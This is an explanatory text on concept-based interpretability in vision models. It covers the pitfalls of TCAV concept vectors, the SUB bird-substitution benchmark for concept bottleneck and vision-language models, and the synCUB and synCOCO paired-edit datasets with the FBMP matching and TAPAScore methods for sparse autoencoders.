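A TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the CAV raises the class score. To fit a CAV for "red" on Elements, an analyst uses positive images that each contain four red elements of various shapes and textures, and negative images sampled at random from the dataset. The analyst also has to choose a layer. In a convolutional network, the layer's activations form an $H \times W$ grid with $D$ numbers at each position, which the analyst flattens into one list before fitting the CAV.

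With only two activations, the vector might be $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the gradient of the class score for one image is $(0.5, -0.2)$, the directional derivative is $S = 0.30 - 0.16 = 0.14$, so the image counts as positive. If the gradient for another image is $(0.1, -0.4)$, $S$ is $0.06 - 0.32 = -0.26$, so that image does not count as positive. If 80 of 100 images have a positive derivative, the TCAV score is 0.8.

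Even random images yield a vector, so Nicolson and colleagues compare each concept's scores with those of vectors fitted only to random images. They fit 30 CAVs per concept, using the same positive images each time but different negative ones, and accept the concept only if a statistical test finds that the two sets of scores differ at $p < 0.01$. The mean score of the random vectors, usually close to 0.5, is the baseline. A score above it indicates that the concept supports the class, and a score below it indicates that the concept counts against the class.

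Because TCAV counts only the signs of the derivatives, it can be unstable when a concept has little influence. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) finds that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$ as the number $N$ of random examples grows. More images therefore make the vector more stable, but Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that the score can still be unstable, because a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of a derivative near zero. They replace the count with a smooth function, so that a derivative near zero contributes about 0.5 instead of either 0 or 1.

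TCAV also fails if only linear steps follow the chosen layer, because the gradient is then the same for every image and a single CAV can score only 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave out the last convolutional layer for this reason. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that researchers commonly use the penultimate layer for concept vectors, so the restriction matters in practice.

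### One concept in several layers

People usually read a TCAV score as a fact about the whole network, although the analyst measures it in one layer. This reading would be safe if the vectors for a concept in different layers had the same effect. Let $T$ be the part of the network that turns activations $a$ in an earlier layer into activations in a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors, $u$ in the earlier layer and $w$ in the later one, consistent if

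$$T(a + u) = T(a) + w$$

for every input.

This is hard to satisfy. For example, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the output by 1, adding 1 to −0.5 raises it by 0.5, and adding 1 to −3 doesn't raise it at all. No single $w$ matches all three changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact consistency requires $T$ to be a linear function, possibly plus a function that repeats at intervals of $u$. They think a trained network is unlikely to have this form.

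Exact equality is a strict requirement, so they also measured the size of the mismatch. For "striped" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the ordinary CAVs in two layers were related but not interchangeable. They matched better than random directions did but less well than a vector optimised to minimise the mismatch, and even that vector left some mismatch.

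The mismatch can reverse a conclusion. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the TCAV score for "cross" suggested a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The shape classifiers were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested, so poor detection does not explain the conflict.

To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues took the share $q$ of layers in which a concept's score is above the random vectors' mean and computed $|2(q - 0.5)|$. The result is 1 if the score is on the same side of the mean in every layer, 0.5 if it is on the same side in three out of four layers, and 0 if the layers are split evenly.

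| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Class–concept pairs tested | 690 | 96 |
| Mean agreement across layers | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs with an even split | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| Pairs with agreement of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |

Most pairs agree well, but about one in four on Elements and one in seven on ImageNet do not. In the ResNet-50, results from one late layer indicated that stripes support the classes "tiger" and "leopard", while earlier layers showed no sensitivity to stripes.

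The recommended check is to fit CAVs in several layers. This tests model faithfulness, because if crosses count against a class in only one layer, the claim is not established for the network as a whole. It is a weak test of concept correctness, since the vectors can detect crosses well in every layer and still give conflicting scores. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that vectors from different layers represent different components of the concept. When they generated images to match the "car" vectors, the early layers produced box-like shapes and the later ones produced recognisable sections of cars.

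He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, found the same instability in three other networks trained on ImageNet. In GoogleNet, the score for "dotted" in the class "zebra" had a standard deviation of 0.218 across layers. They then trained a system to merge the layers' vectors into one and project it back into each layer, which cut the deviation to 0.019. However, the training directly penalises differences between layers, so the smaller spread is not evidence that the new scores are right. In MobileNetV2, the merged vectors gave "zigzagged" a slightly higher average score for zebras than "striped", 0.628 against 0.600.

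### When "red" also means "triangle"

A CAV is named after its probe set, but it may also capture other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues call one concept's vector entangled with a second concept if it also separates images with the second concept from images without it. Their formal definition requires perfect separation, but in the experiments they mostly use the cosine similarity between the two concepts' vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

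They trained a network on each of three versions of the simple dataset. In $E_1$, all combinations of colour, shape and texture are equally likely. In $E_2$, only triangles can be red, though triangles can also be blue or green. In $E_3$, all triangles are red and everything red is a triangle.

The "red" and "triangle" vectors became more similar as the association between the two concepts increased. There was no positive association in $E_1$ and a small one in $E_2$. In $E_3$, the two vectors were almost as similar to each other as repeated fits of the same concept. Concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarities, even in $E_1$. An element has only one colour, so the "red" vector also captured "not blue" and "not green".

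Entanglement then affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers in the $E_1$ network, as they should. In the $E_2$ network, "red" also had a high score.

Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the vectors and think it unlikely that the network used red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images (of 5,000) that contained striped triangles. Striped triangles can also be blue or green, so it is implausible that the network needs red to recognise them. It could still use red, though. In $E_2$, a red striped element is always a striped triangle, so the network could give red some weight without making an error, and the high score for "red" would then be faithful to the network. A red striped circle, which $E_2$ does not allow, would help to test this. If changing the circle from blue to red raised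 the network's score for "striped triangles", the network would be using red. CaCE measures the effect of this kind of intervention.

The probe set may also contribute to the similarity between the vectors. Nicolson and colleagues build the "red" probe images from shapes and textures that occur in the dataset, so in $E_2$ these images would show only red triangles. The experiment would then change both the network and the probe images, and either could explain the similarity.

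Whatever its source, entanglement is a failure of concept correctness, because the vector does not isolate the concept it is named after. It is also a failure of model faithfulness when, for example, the TCAV score for "red" includes the network's sensitivity to triangles. The recommended check is to compare the similarities between vectors with the expected relationships, and to consider that a high TCAV score may come from a related concept.

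On photographs, the similarities mostly made sense. In the ResNet-50, the vectors closest to "field" were "grass" and "earth". "Hedge" was among the closest to "sidewalk". Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the probe photographs, many of which show a hedge beside a path or road.

A later experiment suggests that the problem is widespread in photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted ordinary CAVs for 148 kinds of object in a ResNet-50. For "horse", they then fitted a second classifier whose only positive examples were photographs without a horse that the first classifier had wrongly accepted. Across all 148 concepts, these second classifiers detected the named concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary CAVs and 50% for guessing. The mean cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector was 0.62, higher than the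 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Classification accuracy is the usual evidence that a CAV represents its concept, but it does not rule out that the vector relies heavily on things that tend to accompany the concept.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* separates correlated vectors after training by pushing them towards right angles. But no method could tell from the images in $E_3$ alone which direction is "red" and which is "triangle", because every image with one concept also contains the other.

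### Stripes on the left and stripes on the right

A CAV may respond more strongly to a concept in one part of an image than in another, because each position in the activation grid has its own entries in the vector. Nicolson and colleagues call such a CAV spatially dependent. A user, however, would normally call stripes the same concept wherever they appear.

Suppose a layer has two positions, left and right, and one number at each position measures stripes. An image with stripes on the left gives the activations $(1, 0)$, one with stripes on the right gives $(0, 1)$, and one without stripes gives $(0, 0)$. A probe set with stripes only on the left yields a vector close to $(1, 0)$, and one with stripes only on the right yields a vector close to $(0, 1)$. The left vector gives a score of 0 both to an image with stripes on the right and to an image without stripes.

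For the class "striped triangles on the left", stripes raise the score only when they are on the left, so the gradient might be $(0.5, 0)$. The derivative is then 0.5 along the left vector and 0 along the right one. An analyst who labelled both vectors "stripes" would report that stripes matter in one analysis but not in the other.

Nicolson and colleagues ran this test on a version of Elements with classes that depend on position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the TCAV scores for "striped" and "striped left" were high, while the score for "striped right" often did not differ significantly from that of random vectors. The scores for "triangle" followed the same pattern.

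Here the difference between left and right is informative about the model because the class depends on position. A user can therefore fit such vectors deliberately to test whether a network treats a concept the same way everywhere in the image. If the probe set is lopsided by accident, the vector fails the test of concept correctness because it detects "stripes on the left" but is labelled "stripes". The TCAV score may then miss a real dependence on stripes elsewhere in the image, which also makes the explanation unfaithful to the model.

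The recommended check is a map of the CAV's spatial norms. It arranges the vector back into its grid and computes, for the position in row $i$ and column $j$,

$$n_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{D} v_{ijd}^2}.$$

Positions where a CAV's norm is near zero contribute almost nothing to the directional derivative. In Elements, the maps for "red left" and "red right" had higher norms on the matching side. For ordinary probe sets, the map averaged over many CAVs was even, but the maps of individual ResNet-50 CAVs were uneven, in patterns that changed with the negative images. A single CAV can therefore depend on position even when the probe set has no positional bias.

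Objects in existing photographs are harder to rearrange, so for ImageNet Nicolson and colleagues covered either the middle or the edges of the probe images with grey. The maps again matched the visible region, and for some classes, including "anemone fish", the TCAV scores for the edge and middle versions of a concept fell on opposite sides of the random mean. The grey areas make these images unusual for the network, so this is weaker evidence than the Elements result. In a vision transformer, for which these maps are not available, the TCAV scores on Elements also varied with position, but much less than in a ResNet-50.

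### The checks on skin photographs

Nicolson and colleagues also applied all three checks to photographs of skin lesions. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and fitted CAVs for medical concepts such as irregular streaks. They added three features that should be irrelevant: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture.

The vectors for the irrelevant features detected their concepts with 80% to 90% accuracy. The spatial norms exposed a flaw in the "dark borders" vector, which was strong mainly at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the probe images improved its accuracy but made its spatial norms only slightly more even. The "ruler" vector in one layer suggested that a ruler makes a melanoma diagnosis more likely, and the vector in another suggested the opposite. Their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one over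 the other.

The medical concepts were harder to detect. Accuracy was 50–65% with random lesion photographs as negative examples. Using photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised it to 60–75%, but the similarities between concept vectors then looked wrong. The vector for regular vascular structures was closest to the one for irregular vascular structures, its opposite, possibly because both had the same negative images.

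Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither choice of negative images produced vectors that could give meaningful TCAV scores, because they had no confidence that the vectors represented the medical concepts in their labels. They held this view even though, with either choice, many scores agreed across layers and the irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

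## SUB: bird images with one attribute replaced

In the Elements experiments, the vector for "red" also captured "triangle" when the two concepts usually appeared together. Bird species create the same problem on a larger scale, because each species has its own set of attributes. A CBM may predict a blue crown for a blue jay because the crown in the photograph is blue, or because it recognises the species from other features and fills in the attributes that blue jays usually have. On ordinary photographs, both processes give the same answer. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) separates them with generated pictures in which one attribute is wrong for the species, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

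The usual training labels, one set per species, encourage a model to infer concepts from the species. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model that recognised the species and looked up its labels in a table would reach 100% concept accuracy. In Bader and colleagues' illustration, a CBM predicted exactly the same concepts for the yellow-crowned jay as for an ordinary blue jay, including the blue crown.

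SUB (short for "Substitutions on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011") contains 38,400 images of birds from 33 CUB species, each with one attribute replaced. It covers 32 attributes; the abstract's figure of 45 includes candidates that failed the checks. There are 50 images for each of 768 combinations of species and attribute. Of the 32 attributes, 27 are colours, four are patterns and one is a bill shape, so SUB mostly tests colour. Because the species come from CUB, researchers can test existing CBMs on SUB without retraining them, which they can't do with the invented species of FunnyBirds.

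### Tied Diffusion Guidance

Simply prompting an image generator for a blue jay with a yellow crown often produces an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise. At each step, a network uses the prompt to help estimate the noise remaining in the picture, and the generator removes some of it. Tied Diffusion Guidance runs two of these processes side by side and makes them share part of their noise estimates.

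One process, the reference, has a prompt that names both the species and the new attribute, such as "a photo of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown". The other, the guide, has a prompt that is easier to draw. For colours, a generic bird is enough, as in "a photo of a bird with a yellow crown". For most patterns and for the bill shape, the guide's prompt names a species that naturally has the attribute. To put spots on a cardinal's breast, for example, the guide draws a brown thrasher.

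Both processes start from the same noise. At every step, the method compares their two noise estimates, $\epsilon^R$ for the reference and $\epsilon^G$ for the guide, element by element (roughly, pixel by pixel). It averages the share $\eta$ of elements where the estimates are most alike and leaves the others alone:

$$\bar{\epsilon}^R_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}(\epsilon^R_i + \epsilon^G_i) & \text{if } |\epsilon^R_i - \epsilon^G_i| \text{ is among the smallest share } \eta, \\ \epsilon^R_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

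The guide follows the same rule with the roles reversed. For instance, if the two estimates for an element are 0.30 and 0.34, both processes may use 0.32, but if they are 0.30 and −0.50, each process probably keeps its own.

The share $\eta$ shrinks as the picture takes shape. Let $t$ run from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a finished picture). The schedule is

$$\eta(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t > t_{max}, \\ \left(\dfrac{t - 0.2}{t_{max} - 0.2}\right)^{10} & \text{if } 0.2 \le t \le t_{max}, \\ 0 & \text{if } t < 0.2. \end{cases}$$

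While $\eta$ is 1, the two processes make identical updates to identical noise, so they form a single image that is a compromise between the two prompts. During this phase, the guide can establish the yellow crown. The processes then separate quickly. For colours and shapes, $t_{max}$ is 0.9, so $\eta$ falls to about 0.35 at $t = 0.83$ and about 0.001 at $t = 0.55$. From then on, the reference process follows almost only its own prompt, which names the blue jay. For patterns, which are the hardest to change with FLUX, $t_{max}$ is 0.6, so the shared phase lasts much longer.

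At the end, Bader and colleagues keep the reference image and discard the guide image. The two usually look different but sometimes converge on the same image.

### How people and models checked the images

The method doesn't always work, so most of the effort went into selection. Bader and colleagues first used FLUX to generate 20 ordinary pictures of each CUB species. They kept the 33 species for which a bird classifier, 88% accurate on CUB's test photographs, identified every picture correctly. To choose the attributes, they tested InternVL-2.5-8B, a vision-language model (VLM), on multiple-choice questions about the CUB photographs. It was at least 90% accurate on 45 attributes.

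SUB combines 33 species with 45 attributes, which gives 1,485 pairings, and starts with 500 generated images for each. InternVL has to pick the new attribute in each image from a list of alternatives. For each pairing, SUB keeps the 50 images on which InternVL was correct and most confident. It drops pairings with fewer than 50 correct images, which leaves 831.

In the last round, four volunteers looked at 40 random images per attribute and judged whether the attribute was present and whether the bird still looked like its species. An attribute stayed in only if they judged it present at least 90% of the time. Bader and colleagues also removed individual pairings if the edit was unreliable or changed too much, or if the species already had the attribute.

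The volunteers judged the attribute labels to be 98.9% correct for the 17 SUB attributes that are also among the 112 usual CBM concepts. In CUB, when a species is labelled as having one of these attributes, the person who annotated the individual photograph agreed only 57.5% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues found a higher agreement of 82%, partly because they also counted the many attributes that are absent.

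The images preserved the species less reliably than the attributes. Volunteers recognised the intended species more than half the time for 27 of the 33 species, and more than 90% of the time for only ten. Bader and colleagues accept this because their main aim was to show familiar attributes in unfamiliar combinations. But it affects how to interpret the results, because a model cannot infer a blue jay's attributes from its species if the picture no longer looks like a blue jay.

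### Scoring a blue jay with a yellow crown

SUB has two measures. $S^+$ is the percentage of images in which the model detects the new attribute, and $S^-$ is the percentage in which it does not report the old one. For the yellow-crowned jay, the new attribute is "yellow crown" and the old one is "blue crown". (Yellow crowns appear in the paper's illustration but not in the final set, whose replacement crowns are grey, white, black or pink.) With a threshold of 0.5, three imaginary models might give these scores:

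| Model | "Yellow crown" | "Blue crown" | Counts towards $S^+$ | Counts towards $S^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the crown in the image | 0.93 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Fills in the attributes of a blue jay | 0.04 | 0.96 | No | No |
| Rarely reports any attribute | 0.10 | 0.15 | No | Yes |

The last model shows why neither number is enough alone. A model that never reports any attribute scores 100% on $S^-$ and 0% on $S^+$. More generally, if a model reports attributes at random at a fixed rate, the two numbers add up to 100. It is therefore useful to subtract how often a model still reports the old attribute, $100 - S^-$, from how often it reports the new one, $S^+$. The difference is +100 for a model that always reports what the image shows, around 0 for one that guesses, and −100 for one that always reports the species' usual attributes.

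These measures test concept correctness, but they don't establish object grounding or show whether the final classifier uses the crown colour to pick the species. Suppose a model misclassifies the jay as a species with a yellow crown and predicts that species' attributes. It passes on both measures, even though it may not have used the crown. Checking the attributes that should have stayed the same would help expose this, but $S^+$ and $S^-$ leave them out.

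### Results for concept bottleneck models

Bader and colleagues tested ten CBMs, all based on designs from before 2025. The concept layer and the classifier train together in a "joint" model and separately in an "independent" one. Some models learned from the usual species-level labels and others from the original annotations of each photograph. The labels were either yes-or-no or graded by how certain the annotator was. The fifth column is calculated from the third and fourth.

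| Model | Training labels | $S^+$ | $S^-$ | New minus old | CUB accuracy, same attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | Species, yes-or-no | 40.8 | 51.6 | −7.6 | 95.9 |
| Joint CBM | Species, yes-or-no | 34.3 | 54.0 | −11.7 | 96.1 |
| One network per concept | Species, yes-or-no | 0.4 | 100.0 | +0.4 | 78.3 |
| Concept embedding model | Species, yes-or-no | 45.7 | 87.2 | +32.9 | 77.9 |
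| Independent CBM | Species, graded | 12.9 | 94.0 | +6.9 | 84.8 |
| Joint CBM | Species, graded | 5.8 | 94.0 | −0.2 | 85.8 |
| Independent CBM | Photograph, yes-or-no | 32.8 | 73.6 | +6.4 | 81.6 |
| Joint CBM | Photograph, yes-or-no | 27.1 | 67.1 | −5.8 | 83.4 |
| Independent CBM | Photograph, graded | 11.2 | 91.6 | +2.8 | 80.9 |
| Joint CBM | Photograph, graded | 6.1 | 92.4 | −1.5 | 74.9 |
| People | | 94.0 | 96.8 | +90.8 | 79.4 |

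Every CBM detected the new attribute in fewer than half of the images, while people detected it in 94%. The two standard CBMs with yes-or-no species labels look almost perfect on CUB, but on SUB they predicted the old attribute more often than the new one.

However, the fall from 96% to 41% overstates the loss in performance, because CUB accuracy also counts correct "absent" answers and $S^+$ does not. The model with one network per concept still reaches 78.3% on CUB, even though on SUB it behaves almost exactly like a model that always answers "absent". Bader and colleagues suggest that some of the models may just have a stronger tendency to answer "absent". This would explain the results of all four models trained on graded labels, which rarely reported either the old attribute or the new one.

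SUB shows that the concept scores do not reliably follow the attribute in the image. Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the predicted class, but the results do not support a claim that strong. A CBM that relied only on the predicted class would have a difference near −100, and the lowest in the table is −11.7. The standard CBMs still reported the old attribute in a little under half of the images, so species cues are at most part of the explanation. Differences of a few points mean little, because the old and new attributes are different concepts and a model may report some concepts more readily than others.

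The concept embedding model is an exception. It predicted the new attribute in 45.7% of images and the old one in only 12.8%, so it responded to many of the edits. This seems to conflict with the CUB audit, in which a concept embedding model's scores hardly changed when Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant body part. The two models may not be comparable, since the one in the audit matched 94.9% of the species-level labels and the one in SUB only 81.3%. The tests also differ, because blurring removes evidence that a model can fill in from the species, while substitution adds contrary evidence.

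### Results for vision-language models

Many newer concept-based models inherit the mistakes of a VLM such as CLIP, so Bader and colleagues also tested six such VLMs. For each group of attributes, such as crown colours, a model's answer is the phrase with the highest score, with "none" as an option. A guess is therefore much less likely to be right than in the yes-or-no test.

| Model | $S^+$ | $S^-$ | CUB accuracy, all concepts |
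|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B32 | 39.2 | 73.1 | 79.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 45.5 | 73.2 | 80.1 |
| SigLIP B/16 | 45.2 | 77.5 | 79.2 |
| SigLIP 400m/16 | 45.7 | 81.7 | 79.2 |
| SigLIP2 B/16 | 40.0 | 76.6 | 79.1 |
| EVA-CLIP | 46.8 | 77.6 | 79.4 |
| Guessing | 9.3 | 90.7 | 74.6 |
| People | 92.4 | 97.3 | 65.3 |

The VLMs chose the old attribute in 18% to 27% of images, two to three times the rate expected from guessing. Bader and colleagues call this a form of hallucination. But every model chose the new attribute more often than the old one, so the edit usually had more influence than the species.

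It is also unclear how much of the failure comes from the substitution. On CUB's own photographs, the VLMs were only about five percentage points better than guessing, so they may be poor at naming these attributes on any bird. That low figure is partly due to the labels, since human annotations agreed with them only 65.3% of the time when scored the same way.

InternVL picked the right attribute on every image in SUB because Bader and colleagues discarded the images on which it didn't. This makes it unfair to compare InternVL with other models on the benchmark, but it also means that a model can identify the new attribute in every image.

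### Bad pictures or missing grounding?

Faulty edits are unlikely to be the general explanation for a CBM's failures on SUB. In a separate study, volunteers viewed three images from each pairing and chose the attribute from all the options in its group. They were right 94% of the time without being told the intended answer.

The artificial look of the images is harder to rule out as a cause of the CBMs' errors. The bird classifier that helped select the species had no trouble with ordinary generated birds, so a generated picture does not necessarily confuse a network that learned from photographs. However, that classifier is not one of the CBMs, and Bader and colleagues chose the species because it succeeded on them. They do not report the control that is needed, which is to run the CBMs on generated birds with no substitution. If a CBM detected the blue crown on ordinary generated blue jays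 but missed the yellow crown on edited ones, the style could not explain the difference.

Klotz and colleagues raise the related objection that SUB doesn't show the same bird before and after the change. An edited jay may differ from any other jay in pose, lighting and background as well as in its crown, so a difference in scores between two images may not come from the crown. They built synCUB, which has matched pairs, to test sparse autoencoders.

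Results on real photographs, which do not depend on the quality of a generator, support part of Bader and colleagues' interpretation. Saralajew and colleagues could check where their patch-limited model found its evidence, because each concept score comes from a single patch. With species-level labels, the patch was close to the correct body part for 80% of the head concepts they checked but only 18% of the body concepts. The evidence for wings, bodies and tails often came from the head, which is the part that best identifies a species. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. SUB shows a similar but smaller shift. Among the CBMs trained on yes-or-no labels, switching from species to photograph labels moved the difference between new and old from −7.6 to +6.4 for the independent model and from −11.7 to −5.8 for the joint one. This was mainly because the models predicted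 the old attribute less often, as photograph labels did not improve detection of the new one.

In 2026, Ngo and colleagues used SUB to test their model, which processes each body region in isolation. They compared its score for the new attribute with its score for the attribute the species usually has, which avoids the problem of models that rarely predict any attribute. The new attribute scored higher in 55.9% of the images. Isolation worked much better for changes outside the head, where the new attribute scored higher in 71.9% of images, than for changes on the head, where it did so in only 33.2%.

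A crop of the head excludes the wings and tail but still contains most of what identifies the species, so a network given a jay's face can still predict a blue crown even after the crown is edited. A comparison model, APN-lite, followed the changes to the head in 57.3% of images, so poor visibility of the edits doesn't fully explain the difficulty. Ngo and colleagues' head reader also had to predict 112 attributes at once. They later split it into separate readers for the bill, the crown and forehead, the eye, the throat and the nape, which raised accuracy from 64.3% to 67.0% on CUB species absent from training.

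## synCUB and synCOCO: paired images for testing sparse autoencoders

A mistake on SUB is easy to recognise because each score in a concept bottleneck model belongs to a named concept. The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are only numbered, so before we can test whether latent 412 correctly detects a bird's crown, we have to decide what it is supposed to detect. Klotz and colleagues first use human labels to match latents to concepts, then edit one concept in an image and check whether the matched latents switch on or off.

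### Latents without names

People usually name a latent by looking at the images that activate it most strongly or by having a language model describe them. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) calls using a language model this way "unprincipled". Existing studies check the descriptions by eye or with CLIP similarity scores, but neither method shows whether a description captures what the latent responds to.

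A concept may also have no single latent that corresponds to it. It can split across several latents, as in the earlier example of a striped belly. A general latent can stay inactive on cases that more specialised latents cover, so a "bird" latent might not activate for owls. And two concepts that often occur together can merge into one latent.

A named direction may not even reappear when the SAE is retrained. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE several times, changing only the random seed, and paired the most similar directions from different runs. For the TopK SAE, a common design, the average cosine similarity between paired directions was 0.54. They say that, as a first approximation, half of the concepts return in the next run.

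### Pairs that differ in one respect

To make synCUB, Klotz and colleagues took CUB photographs of the 33 species in SUB and gave the image generator FLUX.2 two pictures at a time. The base image shows the bird to edit, and the reference image shows another bird with the desired attribute. They prompted the generator to change only that attribute and preserve the bird's identity, pose and background. For example, the edit might change a plain breast to a spotted one, which removes one attribute and adds another.

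synCOCO applies the idea to everyday scenes from COCO, with object labels as the concepts. Here the generator only removes objects, because adding them often makes a scene implausible (a room without its table is no place for a car). Klotz and colleagues chose the kind of object with the fewest instances in the picture, or the largest one in case of a tie, and had the generator remove every instance.

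| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Change | One attribute of a bird | One kind of object disappears |
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs flagged by a classifier | 54% | 72% |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects covered | 43 | 79 |

The classifier in the third row is a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs. It flagged a pair if it misjudged the changed attribute or object in either picture. Four of the researchers then reviewed flagged pairs by hand. They also reviewed all 2,504 synCOCO pairs that the classifier had passed, so a person has approved every pair in that dataset. They rejected 36% of the 2,504, mostly because part of the object was still there.

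The check on synCUB was weaker because people reviewed only the flagged pairs, of which they removed 130. In a later blind check of 300 pairs, reviewers rejected 10.7% of the unflagged ones, and Klotz and colleagues estimated the remaining error rate at roughly 10%. The rate may be a little higher because some faulty flagged pairs probably remain. The blind reviewers rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs, while the original review had removed only about 8%.

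### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

The matching uses the original photographs and their human labels. For each attribute, the labels form a row $y$ of ones and zeros, with one entry per image. Each latent gets a similar row $z_l$, with a 1 for every image where its activation is above zero. The task is to find a small group of latents, called a coalition, whose rows together reproduce $y$.

Two numbers describe how well a latent fits. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's active images that have the attribute, and recall $R$ is the share of images with the attribute in which the latent is active. The $F_\beta$ score combines them:

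$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the usual F1 score, which weights the two equally. A smaller $\beta$ favours precision.

Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP) builds the coalition one latent at a time. Its eleven lines do the following:

1. Copy the labels $y$ into a residual $r$, which marks the images still to explain.
2. Set the approximation $\hat{y}$ to all zeros.
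3. Start with an empty coalition $S$.
4. Repeat lines 5 to 10 at most $k$ times.
5. Find the latent $l^*$ whose row has the highest $F_\beta$ score against the residual.
6. Delete from the residual every image in which $l^*$ is active: $r \leftarrow r \wedge \neg z_{l^*}$.
7. Add those images to the approximation: $\hat{y} \leftarrow \hat{y} \vee z_{l^*}$.
8. Compute the F1 score of the new approximation against the full labels $y$ and compare it with the old one.
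9. If the score has not risen, stop and leave $l^*$ out.
10. Otherwise, add $l^*$ to $S$.
11. Return $S$.

Suppose there are six images, the first four have the attribute, and the SAE has three latents.

| | Row | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 111100 | | | | |
| Latent A | 110000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Latent B | 001100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
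| Latent C | 111011 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

If each attribute could have only one latent, the best possible F1 score would be 0.67. FBMP with F0.5 selects A first (B is tied with it), which leaves the residual 001100. It selects B next because B matches this residual exactly. The approximation is now 110000 OR 001100 = 111100, and the F1 score is 1. This is the maximum, so the procedure stops with A and B.

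Selecting by F1 could give a worse result here, because all three latents tie in the first round. Selecting C first would leave the residual 000100 and B would come next, giving the approximation 111111 and a final score of 0.8. OR can only add images, so no later latent can remove C's false positives on the last two images. This is why Klotz and colleagues favour precision in the selection.

The overall matching score is the average F1 score over all attributes. Its printed formula (Equation 3) uses the AND symbol, but the algorithm combines latents with OR. Only OR makes sense, because combining A and B with AND would give 000000 and a score of 0 for a perfect pair.

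Klotz and colleagues recommend $\beta = 0.5$ and at most three latents per attribute, because the scores hardly improve beyond that. The step-by-step selection matters more as coalitions grow. In one comparison on COCO with a limit of ten latents, FBMP reached a matching score of 0.34 (after subtracting the score of an untrained SAE), while taking the ten latents with the best individual F1 scores gave only 0.08.

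Klotz and colleagues convert activations to ones and zeros, deliberately discarding their strength, because they consider a latent badly disentangled if it means one thing when weakly active and another when strongly active. They also tried a matching method that keeps the strengths, but the latents it selected responded less well to edits at nearly every dictionary size.

### Scoring the response to an edit

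A latent can match a concept well only because it responds to something that often appears with that concept in the photographs. In one SAE, the top four images for the latent that best matched "sports ball" were all of tennis, and one had no visible ball. If someone removed the ball from a tennis photograph, a latent for tennis in general would probably stay active.

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures this. Let $z$ be the ones and zeros before an edit and $\hat{z}$ those after it. $I_{\text{add}}$ is the coalition matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and $I_{\text{rem}}$ is the coalition for the attribute that it removes. A coalition counts as on if at least one of its latents is on, so the signed responses are

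$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} z_i, \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} z_i.$$

Each is 1 if the coalition switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, and

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

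Suppose a solid breast becomes spotted in ten pairs. The "spotted" coalition switches on in six pairs, switches off in one and doesn't change in three, so $\Delta_{\text{add}} = (6-1)/10 = 0.5$. The "solid" coalition switches off in four pairs and on in one, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = (1-4)/10 = -0.3$. The TAPAScore is $0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8$. A perfect SAE would score 2 on synCUB but 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added and $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to 0.

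The subtraction also helps on synCUB when a single latent for bird breasts in general is the whole coalition for both "solid" and "spotted", because its two responses are equal and cancel out.

TAPAScore does not cover the latents matched to the other attributes, which should not change. Klotz and colleagues measured those separately and found an average absolute change of 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB. The 0.21 means that editing one attribute flipped the coalitions of about one in five attributes that should have stayed the same, though they describe this as low drift. Some of it is expected, since "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share a latent for yellow. Faulty edits could explain some of the rest.

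### Scores for an untrained SAE

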